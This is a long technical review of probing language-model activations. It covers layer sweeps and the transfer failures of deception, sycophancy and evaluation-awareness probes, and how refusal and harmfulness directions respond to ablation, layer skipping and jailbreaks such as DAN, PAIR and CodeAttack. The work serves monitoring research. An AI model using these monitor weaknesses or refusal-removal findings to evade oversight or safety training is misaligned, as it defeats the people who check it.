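Distribution shift complicates the measurement. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers on a synthetic statistics task in which the best possible prediction is known. When the data shifted, the gain in share of variance explained from adding the model's activations to a probe on simple inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31. This drop doesn't show that the representation got worse, because the largest gain available from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the activations still supplied about 95%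 of it. A joint probe's advantage could shrink on new data for the same reason, without any fault in the probe.

### Control tasks

A probe with many weights can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

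| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

ELMo is an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the small gain on the real task may be due to extra capacity. Selectivity can also change which of ELMo's layers looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

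The same check should apply to a joint probe. If its advantage is as large on the control task as on the real one, the extra layers may only be helping it memorise.

Not everyone accepts control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe learning the task is no different from the representation encoding it, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. This follows if the aim is to estimate Shannon information. But the same argument makes every layer equivalent, and they also call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more practical problem. A prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption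 that only the probe can explain success on random labels. A representation that makes word identity easy to read will also raise the control score, as ELMo's first layer did.

The method also has to randomise over whatever the probe could exploit, which is often not the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied outperform this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

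The obvious features for a deception probe to exploit are false statements and a deceptive tone. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, describes tests that keep these features but remove the intent to deceive. Existing deception probes often raised false alarms on sarcasm, on a model reciting an actor's lines and on translations of deceptive sentences. Garg's check, which takes less work, is to train a classifier on the text alone and see how close its accuracy comes to the probe's. For published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and economic status, text classifiers reached 92% to 98% accuracy and the probes 94% to 98%. A joint probe that beats a one-layer probe on data like these may just be better at detecting cues in the text.

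### A signal that a later layer erases

The earlier two-layer example, in which a joint probe cancelled a nuisance, also works when the useless layer comes second. Let s be the label, +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest, and let n be noise unrelated to the label, with mean zero and standard deviation 3. At an early layer, one coordinate of the activation holds s + n. By a later layer, the model has erased s from this coordinate, leaving only n.

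At the early layer, the difference in score between a random deceptive text and a random honest one has mean 2 and standard deviation 3√2 ≈ 4.24. With normally distributed noise, the deceptive text scores higher with probability Φ(2/4.24) ≈ 0.68, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Reader | What it scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer alone | s + n | 0.68 |
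| Later layer alone | n | 0.50 |
| Average of separately fitted probes | s + n, almost unchanged | about 0.68 |
| Joint probe | (s + n) − n = s | 1.00 |

As before, averaging fails because the best weight for the useless layer's own probe is zero. With 1,000 training examples, chance correlations would typically move that weight slightly away from zero and leave the average between 0.67 and 0.70.

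A linear probe gets about 0.08 bits of usable information about the label from the early layer alone and none from the later layer alone. Given the early layer, the later layer adds the remaining 0.92 bits, but a layer sweep, which tests each layer separately, would rank it last.

Statisticians call a feature like the later layer a suppressor variable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of predicting a disease from blood pressure. Age may be unrelated to the disease, but blood pressure varies with age, so a model given the patient's age can adjust the blood pressure reading for it. They warn that a large weight does not show that a feature is related to the target. In the example above, the joint probe gives both layers weights of equal size, although the later layer alone contains no information about deception. A joint probe's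 weights therefore don't show where a model represents deception.

### What the example assumes

The example works only if the two layers share almost exactly the same noise. If the later layer holds n plus fresh noise with standard deviation 1, the best joint probe has an AUROC of 0.93. If the fresh noise is as large as n, the AUROC drops to 0.75, not far above that of the early layer alone. The relation between the layers also has to hold on new data. If the later layer held 3n on some new kind of text, the fitted probe would compute s − 2n and its AUROC would fall to 0.59, which is worse than ignoring the later layer.

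A less obvious condition is that the early layer must also hold s in another form, which a linear probe on that token cannot read. This is because the model computes the later layer from the early one, and it needs s to turn s + n into n. Attention could fetch s from another token. Or s could be the product of two other coordinates, a and b, each of them +1 or −1. A linear probe cannot multiply a by b, but the model's feed-forward network can compute the product and subtract it. The joint probe succeeds because the model has already done this multiplication, and the difference between the layers gives the result. A probe with a hidden layer could compute a × b from the early layer alone.

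Real models do erase information from earlier layers. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer transformer in which six of the eight attention heads in one layer write in the opposite direction to an earlier head's output. After that layer's attention, only 12% of the earlier head's contribution remained in the residual stream. When those six heads were blocked from reading the earlier head's output, 91% remained. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) shows that linear probes on Llama-2-7b become steadily worse at identifying the current and previous tokens as depth increases.

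The shared noise is plausible too, since a layer that subtracts s from the residual stream leaves n behind by default.

As in the earlier two-layer example, though, a one-layer probe may solve the problem, in this case by using the early layer's other coordinates to cancel the noise. A joint fit is needed only when the noise is hard to read at the layer that has the signal and easy to read at another. Erasure alone does not guarantee that condition, and the studies of erasure did not test for it. Cancellation across layers is probably less common than erasure.

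### Where the training lesson does apply

The lesson from training applies whenever a loss on intermediate activations changes something that later computation depends on. For example, Inception v3, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio also probed, has an auxiliary branch that adds a loss partway through the network during training and that developers can discard afterwards. This is milder than greedy training because gradients from the final output still reach the early layers. But the more weight the extra loss has, the closer this comes to greedy training, and the greater the risk of losing the information that Wang and colleagues designed InfoPro to preserve.

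When a developer fine-tunes a model with a probe's loss, gradients pass through the probe into the model, so the model is no longer frozen. The layers up to the probe change in whatever way lowers that loss, and only an additional loss on the output protects what later layers need. Training against a probe can also make it unreliable, since the activations may change while the behaviour the probe is supposed to detect stays the same.

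Training a feature dictionary doesn't change the model's weights, but the training loss determines which parts of an activation the dictionary keeps. A probe that reads the dictionary's features instead of the raw activation can't recover the rest.

A detector that combines separately fitted probes can lose information in a similar way. Each probe reduces thousands of numbers to one score, and its own loss determines what that score preserves. In the erasure example, the later layer's score is constant given enough data, so no method of combining the two scores can recover s. Fitting the probes separately is greedy training of the detector, with the one-layer probes as the early blocks. The difference is that the raw activations remain available, so the developer can discard the scores and fit a joint probe instead.

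## At what depth deception, hallucination and other properties become readable

A developer who fits a one-layer probe usually chooses the layer with a layer sweep. Published sweeps have put the best layer almost anywhere between the first and the last. Some of that spread is probably real, but a lot comes from how researchers ran the sweeps. If each property were most readable at about the same depth in every model and dataset, one well-chosen layer would usually be enough and a joint probe would add little.

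Researchers compare models with different numbers of layers by dividing a layer's number by its model's total. Layer 12 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.38.

### What the sweeps found

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested for deception in six Qwen-based models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had the models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then fitted a logistic regression to the last token's activation at each layer to distinguish the two. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model, and then declined slightly. Peak accuracy was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and about 90% in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

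The probe scores near chance on early layers partly because it reads only the last token, and attention has not yet moved much information about the argument into that token.

Many other deception sweeps use instructed pairs, in which a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) tells the model to be honest or deceptive. The researcher supplies the same truncated true statement as the model's response in both cases, so the probe reads identical tokens and only the system prompt differs. With 306 such facts, Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 12 of 32 (38% depth) in Llama-3.1-8B. They compare this with layer 22 of 80 (28% depth), which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used for Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a peak at layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B for telling truthful from deceptive instructions.

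*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) asked four Gemma 3 models factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts, and fitted probes to the last token of each response. From the smallest model to the largest, the best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62.

Bajwa and Poesio also tested probes for two other properties across layers. Their high-stakes probe separates requests where a mistake could do serious harm, such as a question about a dam that might fail, from requests such as help designing a park. Their sycophancy probe detects replies that agree with a user's false claim. The best layers were 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy, both well after the best layer for deception. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex properties become readable later. The deception probe reads a median of six tokens and only has to detect one instruction,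 whereas the high-stakes probe reads a median of 58 tokens describing a whole situation. The sycophancy probe has to combine the reply's stance with the truth of the claim. Marks and Tegmark had similarly found that truth became readable at later layers for structurally complex statements.

Three properties in one model are weak evidence for a rule, though. Bajwa and Poesio also report that McKenzie and colleagues used the same high-stakes training data with a 70-billion-parameter model and chose layer 31 of 80, a relative depth of 0.39. The deception layer in the 8-billion-parameter model lies at about the same relative depth. The larger model may compute the stakes at an earlier relative depth, but the difference could also arise because McKenzie and colleagues used a different kind of probe and picked the layer by accuracy instead of AUROC.

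A hallucination probe can run before the model has written anything, by reading only the prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sampled ten answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share of wrong ones. The probe learns a vector q that sets how much each token's activation h(j) counts:

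weight of token j = exp(q·h(j)) / Σₖ exp(q·h(k))

It then applies logistic regression to the weighted average. They tried five depths: the first layer, the last, and the layers one quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The best depth varied with the model and the question set, and the intermediate layers were usually among the best. Testing five depths can locate a peak only to within about a quarter of the network.

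In these studies, evaluation awareness means information in the activations that separates test prompts from prompts in real use. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer of 11 models, using answer-token activations from 203 synthetic pairs. Manek tested these directions on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half about evaluation and half about deployment, and averaged the scores over each question's tokens.

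In Qwen 2.5, the best layer for reading evaluation awareness was near the end at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97), in the middle at 7 billion (0.56), and near the start at 14 and 32 billion (0.02 and 0.03). In Gemma 2, it was at 0.89 and 0.98 in the two smaller models and at 0.30 in the largest. Manek concludes that evaluation awareness becomes readable at earlier layers as models in these two families grow. The two small Llama 3.2 models peaked in the middle and showed no such shift. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 35 models and found a median relative depth of 0.46.

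| Property | Study | Models | Relative depth of best layer | Score (AUROC unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, arguing for wrong answers | Boxo and colleagues | six, 1.5B to 14B | about 0.67 | accuracy from under 70% to about 90% |
| Deception, instructed | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.964 on role-playing |
| Deception, instructed | Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 1.000 in cross-validation |
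| Deception, instructed | Kumar | Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.31, 0.97, 0.48, 0.44 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| High stakes | Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.949 in cross-validation |
| High stakes | McKenzie and colleagues | a 70B model | 0.39 | about 0.96 on real conversations |
| Sycophancy | Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.940 in cross-validation |
| Hallucination, before generation | Miftakhova and Zaytsev | five, up to 9B | varies, often intermediate | 0.59 to 0.86 |
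| Evaluation awareness | Manek | 11, 0.5B to 32B | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.586 to 0.873 |
| Evaluation awareness | Nayan and colleagues | 35, 0.5B to 14B | median 0.46 | 0.595 to 0.860 |

For properties other than evaluation awareness, the best layer to probe is usually between a quarter and two-thirds of the way through the model. The one clear exception is Kumar's 4-billion-parameter model. For a developer with no other information, the middle layer is therefore a better starting point than the last.

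The table doesn't support anything more precise than that, and a relative depth that works in one model can be a poor choice in another. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this can hurt scores that predict when a Qwen or Gemma model will answer wrongly. With each model's own best range of layers, a score fitted on one model and applied to the other had an AUROC of 0.900 or 0.943, depending on the direction of transfer. With Qwen's relative range in both models, these fell to 0.811 and 0.891. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked Gemma's range using Gemma's own results.

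### How much the choice of peak means

Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest score. For deception, layers 11 to 20 were nearly tied, so layer 12 is close to an arbitrary pick from a third of the network. Those layers span relative depths of 0.34 to 0.63, which include or come close to most of the other deception peaks in the table, so the studies' results may be consistent. Near-ties probably also explain why Kumar's peak depth jumps from 0.31 to 0.97 and back to 0.48, since every peak score is 0.998 or above and a difference in the third decimal place can decide which layer ranks first.

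Choosing the layer on test data inflates its reported score, because the highest of many noisy scores is, on average, too high. Bajwa and Poesio avoided this by choosing layers through cross-validation on the training data. Manek chose the best layer and measured its AUROC on the same 400 test questions, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev included test data in their layer comparison.

The bias is easy to estimate for Manek's test set. With 200 questions of each kind, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.029, so the best of 46 independent useless probes would score about 0.56 on average. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, which lowers that figure somewhat, but the peak for the 46-layer Gemma 2 27B was only 0.586. Its location at a relative depth of 0.30 is therefore weak evidence, and it is the only early peak among the three Gemma 2 models. The other models' peaks are too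 high for sampling error to explain.

Useless probes can score well for other reasons too. If two groups of prompts differ in topic or length, a random direction will often separate them to some extent, and a larger test set won't fix that. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this problem with a probe meant to detect when a model that is splitting a text into claims replaces the text's content with its own beliefs. The probe had a high AUROC at many layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but random directions did about as well. After statistical correction, the probe beat the random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them.

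They also withdrew their earlier finding that the probe transfers only above a minimum model size, because it depended on a single selected layer. They now recommend publishing the full layer curve along with a matched control, random-direction probes, and a probe fitted on the target data for reference. Few of the sweeps in the table include all of these.

### The best layer changes with the dataset

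Manek used the same probing method and benchmark as Nayan and colleagues, and their results closely match for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models. Both studies select layer 6 in the 1-billion-parameter model and layer 12 in the 3-billion-parameter one, and the AUROCs differ by at most 0.013. For Gemma 2 9B, however, Manek's best layer is 41 of 42, while Nayan and colleagues found layer 4 best in both the base and the instruction-tuned version. Their AUROCs at layer 4 (0.755 and 0.707) are higher than Manek's maximum over all layers (0.660), so the two pipelines must differ in some detail that affects the results.

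The late-to-early shift doesn't appear consistently in newer model families either. In the Gemma 3 base models that Nayan and colleagues tested, the best layer moved later with size, from a relative depth of 0.64 at 1 billion parameters to 0.97 at 4 billion and 0.98 at 12 billion. In the instruction-tuned versions, it moved slightly earlier, from 0.44 to 0.34. The best layer in Qwen3-14B was 33 with reasoning mode off and 6 with it on, even though the weights are identical and the AUROCs are nearly equal (0.684 and 0.696).

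Changing the test set had an even larger effect. Nayan and colleagues took directions fitted on the synthetic pairs and tested them on a second dataset, which combines both benchmark-style and casual wording with both test and real-use purposes, so that format no longer predicts the answer. The table shows the best layer and its AUROC on each dataset.

| Model | Situational Awareness questions | Format-controlled prompts |
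|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | layer 4 (0.755) | layer 4 (0.712) |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | layer 4 (0.707) | layer 12 (0.718) |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | layer 32 (0.773) | layer 2 (0.752) |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | layer 13 (0.755) | layer 33 (0.673) |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | layer 46 (0.696) | layer 2 (0.665) |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | layer 16 (0.810) | layer 47 (0.728) |

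In four of these six models, the best layer moved from one end of the network to the other, or from the first half to the last layer listed. A developer who chose the layer using one dataset would not have known about this shift. By contrast, rewording the Situational Awareness questions never moved the best layer by more than two places in the ten Gemma models tested.

Much of the instability probably arises because these sweeps take each direction from one dataset and score it on another. The curve therefore shows where that particular direction transfers, and a low score does not mean that the property is unreadable at that layer. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Nayan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the benchmark's own questions. It had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out questions, compared with 0.707 for the best transferred direction. The difference between the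 two kinds of question was therefore almost perfectly readable in this model, by the usual definition of "readable".

This also helps to explain some very uneven curves. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the AUROCs for layers 11 to 15 of Gemma 3 4B were 0.62, 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72. The fitted direction probably happens to line up with the test data's difference at some layers and not at others. The information itself is unlikely to disappear at layer 12, return at layer 13 and disappear again at layer 14, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. The unevenness isn't just sampling error either, since Nayan and colleagues also got about 0.75 at layer 13 of the instruction-tuned model. The researchers used the peaks of these curves to decide where to intervene on the model.

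The results of a layer sweep also depend on token position. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares probes at different positions and finds that the best is just before the model starts reasoning. The best probe there had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Four contrastive directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, although one of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark. A layer sweep at a poorly chosen token could miss a signal that is easy to read a few tokens away.

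### Surface cues

In Manek's results, the best relative depth for reading evaluation in Qwen 2.5 14B is 0.021, which is layer 1 of 48. Manek takes activations before each layer's attention, so an activation at layer 1 is just the token's embedding and contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. This points to a simpler explanation than the one Manek suggests, which is that evaluation is readable from early layers because large models may represent it as an abstract property of the whole prompt.

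The direction at that depth comes from the answer tokens alone, for example the difference between the embeddings of "A" and "B". The score averages how far each word in the question points along that direction. It depends only on which words appear and how often, so it can't reflect awareness of anything. It still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.754, close to the best result in the Qwen family (0.792). The evaluation and deployment questions evidently use different words, so a text-only classifier, which Garg recommends as a check, would have been a useful comparison.

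Prompt format is another cue. Nayan and colleagues cite work by Viliana Devbunova (2026), who found that probes trained to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary chats mostly track the format. They also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B that differ between evaluation and deployment prompts. Most of the features with large differences responded to formatting, including one that fired on the scaffolding of question-and-answer problems.

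Deception probes can do well by detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie. In Kumar's factual questions, 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. A probe that detected actual lies perfectly and gave every true answer the same low score would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855 against these labels if 29% of the "deceptive" responses were true, and 0.795 if 41% were. The real probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have been detecting something closer to the instruction. A layer sweep on such data finds the depth at which the model's response to the instruction is readable, which may differ from the depth at which a lie is readable.

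The same arithmetic applies to sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio included honest agreements, where the user was right, as 29% of the negative training examples. A probe that detected only agreement would correctly rank 71% of the pairs of sycophantic and negative examples and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.855. Their best layer scored 0.940, so the probe must use something more than agreement, but agreement alone could account for most of the score. They note that they did not test sycophantic replies against honest agreements separately, so it's unclear whether layer 19 is the best layer for reading sycophancy or just a good one for reading agreement.

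### Wrong layer or different direction

Suppose a probe fitted to instructed lies fails on lies told in role-play. Role-played lies may be most readable at a different layer, in which case a probe that reads more layers might help. Or the model may represent them along a different direction, so that a probe trained only on instructed lies has the wrong weights at whichever layers it reads. Kumar tried to distinguish these explanations by testing probes in three conditions, all of which use training data from one kind of deception (the source) and test data from another (the target).

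| Condition | Layer used for fitting | Layer used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | source's best layer | source's best layer |
| C2 | source's best layer | target's best layer |
| C3 | target's best layer | target's best layer |

C2 − C1 is the gain from moving the probe to the target's best layer while keeping its old weights. This alone does not fairly test whether the layer was the problem, because a direction that works at one layer may work badly at another even on the source data. C3 therefore fits new weights at the target's best layer, still using only source data, and C3 − C2 is the gain from refitting. If the layer was the problem, C3 should recover most of the lost performance. If C3 also fails, the source data produced the wrong direction at a layer where a probe trained on the target would do well.

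The two steps together lowered AUROC by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model, leaving a shortfall of 0.336, and by 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter model, leaving a shortfall of 0.425. Kumar concludes that the failure is "geometric rather than layer-mismatch-driven".

This is fairly strong evidence against the wrong-layer explanation. However, the target's best layer is the best one for a probe trained on target data, and a probe trained on source data might transfer better at another layer. Running C3 at every layer would settle this. A developer would still need labelled target data to pick the layer, and could train a probe on that data directly.

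A single layer also has many directions that a deception probe can use. Boxo and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. In Kumar's models, a probe restricted to the first principal component (the direction along which the data vary most) had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, while five components were enough to exceed 0.90 in every model. Training probes on two different datasets can therefore easily produce different directions.

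In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much the layer matters compared with other choices. They trained 2,000 instructed-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive system prompts, the set of true facts, the tokens used and the layer. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among these factors, and repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B.

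| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. On Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, all between the middle of the network and about three-quarters of the way through. Including very early layers would probably have raised the layer's share. The team wrote 57 prompt pairs, some aimed at specific kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The result still shows that, within the range where most developers would look, the training prompts matter far more than the exact layer.

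They then fixed the layer at 20 and tested probes on ten deception datasets. The standard prompt pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, had 0.721. Using the test results to choose the best prompt pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, which is therefore an upper limit. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies told under pressure, where a prompt pair about dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

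Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so honest and deceptive responses were separable at this layer in nearly all of them, though some of that may come from surface cues. The standard probe failed because its direction was wrong for the data, which agrees with Kumar's result.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) offers an explanation for the bad directions. The directions a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training data, while others carry the contrast in a more abstract form that transfers. The researchers had a language model examine the texts that most and least activate each principal component, and kept the components that looked likely to transfer. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best possible selection on insider-trading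 reports, and 25% on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

Reading more layers would not fix this by itself. A joint probe trained on the same narrow data can use more directions, but nothing in its loss favours the ones that transfer. More varied training data can help, even with one-layer probes. Kumar tested such probes on prompts rewritten in eight styles, such as slang, poetry and pirate talk. When trained only on neutral prompts, the 27-billion-parameter model's probe had a mean AUROC of 0.485 across the eight styles. When trained on neutral prompts and four of the styles, it scored 0.983 on the other four. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same change raised the mean from 0.759 to 0.979.

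## When the readable layer is not the layer that decides behaviour

A layer sweep doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe reads or which layers determine its answer. To find out, a researcher has to change something inside the model and check whether the output changes.

### Readable and used

The crudest method is to skip layer l, so its update u(l) never enters the residual stream. If the answer changes, it depended on something that layer does. But skipping removes everything the layer does, not just the computation of interest.

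Steering is more selective. The researcher adds a direction v to an activation, with c setting the strength, or removes the activation's component along that direction (v̂ is v scaled to length 1):

h′ = h + c·v  or  h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, because strong steering may produce activations that no real text would.

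A researcher can also run the model on a second prompt and copy an activation from that run into the run on the first prompt. The copied activation is realistic, but it carries over every difference between the two prompts.

*Decodability is Not Causality* removes features from a model's activations to test whether a probe reads the same features the model uses. The researchers studied a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with the model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activation into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these twice, by how strongly the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and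 removing random features changed 1%. A probe can therefore be accurate while putting much of its weight on features that have little effect on the answer.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Harmful requests are a good test case because a model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), computed a difference-of-means direction at one layer. Removing it from every layer and token largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. These directions differed, but steering with any of them had a similar effect.

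Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates these two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including the model's mistakes: harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's activations on these instructions clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, where the chat template ends, they clustered by whether the model refused.

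Zhao and colleagues note that the second result could also have occurred because the model misjudged those instructions. They tested this by appending a "Certainly" or "No" question about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Without the appended question, adding either direction makes the model refuse. The difference in answers is therefore good evidence that the directions have different roles.

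### Skipping one layer after harm is readable

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied models that skip layers for some tokens to save computation. One such version of Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 41.67% of the requests in a test set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), compared with 8.33% for the full model. Li and Harris also fitted a linear probe for harmfulness to the last input token at each layer, and its AUROC was 0.946 by layer 16 of 32. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts still received a harmful answer after scoring as harmful at layer 20.

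They then either ran or skipped a single later layer while the model processed the prompt. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report when layer 21 ran, but wrote it when layer 21 was skipped. The activations at layer 16 were the same in both runs, so no probe there could have predicted the difference.

Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six prompt-layer pairs and left 170 other refusals unchanged, a reversal rate of 3.4%. Running a layer that the model would otherwise have skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Li and Harris don't report how many harmful answers stayed harmful, so the reversal rate in that direction is unknown. The six reversals show that a readable danger signal does not guarantee a refusal, but they are weak evidence that any particular layer makes the decision, because the response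 to a borderline prompt might change under any disturbance of similar size.

In an unmodified model, layer 16 as a whole already determines whether the model will refuse, but a simple probe may be unable to read that outcome until later layers compute it.

Single layers had larger effects when the model was already skipping several. On a set of jailbreak prompts with a harmful-answer rate of 50.0%, restoring layer 18 or 20 during prompt processing lowered the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. These rates are all multiples of 1/32, so the set may have been small.

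The timing of the computation also mattered:

| Skipped layers restored during | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| neither phase | 41.67% | 12.0% |
| prompt processing | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| answer writing | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Most of the protection comes from layers that run before the model writes its first word, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding about the end of the prompt. But restoring only those layers also more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, so part of the gain comes from a general increase in refusals.

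Li and Harris also took a request for a tutorial on repairing authentication flaws and replaced its last token's activation at layer 16 with one from a request for a tutorial on exploiting them. The model first said that it could not provide tutorials, then outlined how to make the repairs. A random replacement of the same length did not produce the refusal. This is a single example, but it suggests that later layers do use the information at layer 16, though they can still change the outcome.

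### Harmfulness and refusal at different depths

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell through layers 20 to 28. A probe cannot easily distinguish recognition of harm from refusal where the two directions nearly coincide, but in the late layers an input can activate one direction without the other.

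Both directions in this measurement come from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and differ only in token position, so some of the change in similarity could reflect the tokens themselves. Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the model's responses, where they could compare refusals with harmful answers directly. In Llama, the similarity between these directions fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27.

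The pattern does not hold for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the similarity between the prompt directions was only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak like Llama's. The similarity between the response directions rose with depth, from 0.42 to 0.69. A developer can't assume that harmfulness and refusal separate in a model's late layers without measuring their similarity there.

Chua and colleagues then looked at successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama:

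| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both directions in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (asks the model to play a persona) | active | suppressed | strongly active |
| PAIR (rewords the request) | below harmless prompts | active | strongly active |
| CodeAttack (hides the request in code) | close to harmless prompts | close to harmless prompts | weakly active |

A harmfulness probe on the prompt would probably catch DAN and miss PAIR. The refusal direction is also an imperfect predictor of behaviour, since it was active in PAIR prompts that the model still answered.

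To fix this, they fine-tuned the model to activate both directions together on harmful prompts. The average success rate of four attacks on Llama fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, compared with 15.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The model trained with the new method also refused far fewer harmless requests (3.5% against 23.9% on one test). Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal seems to change behaviour, although the method also trains directly on refusal text. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29%, probably because its prompts barely activate either direction.

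A probe for a different kind of refusal also worked best late in the network. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to Qwen3-1.7B as it answered factual questions. The probes that distinguished refusals from wrong answers improved with depth and reached their highest AUROC, 0.944, at the last block. Probes for whether the answer was correct peaked in the middle of the network, though features of the prompt explained much of their apparent success.

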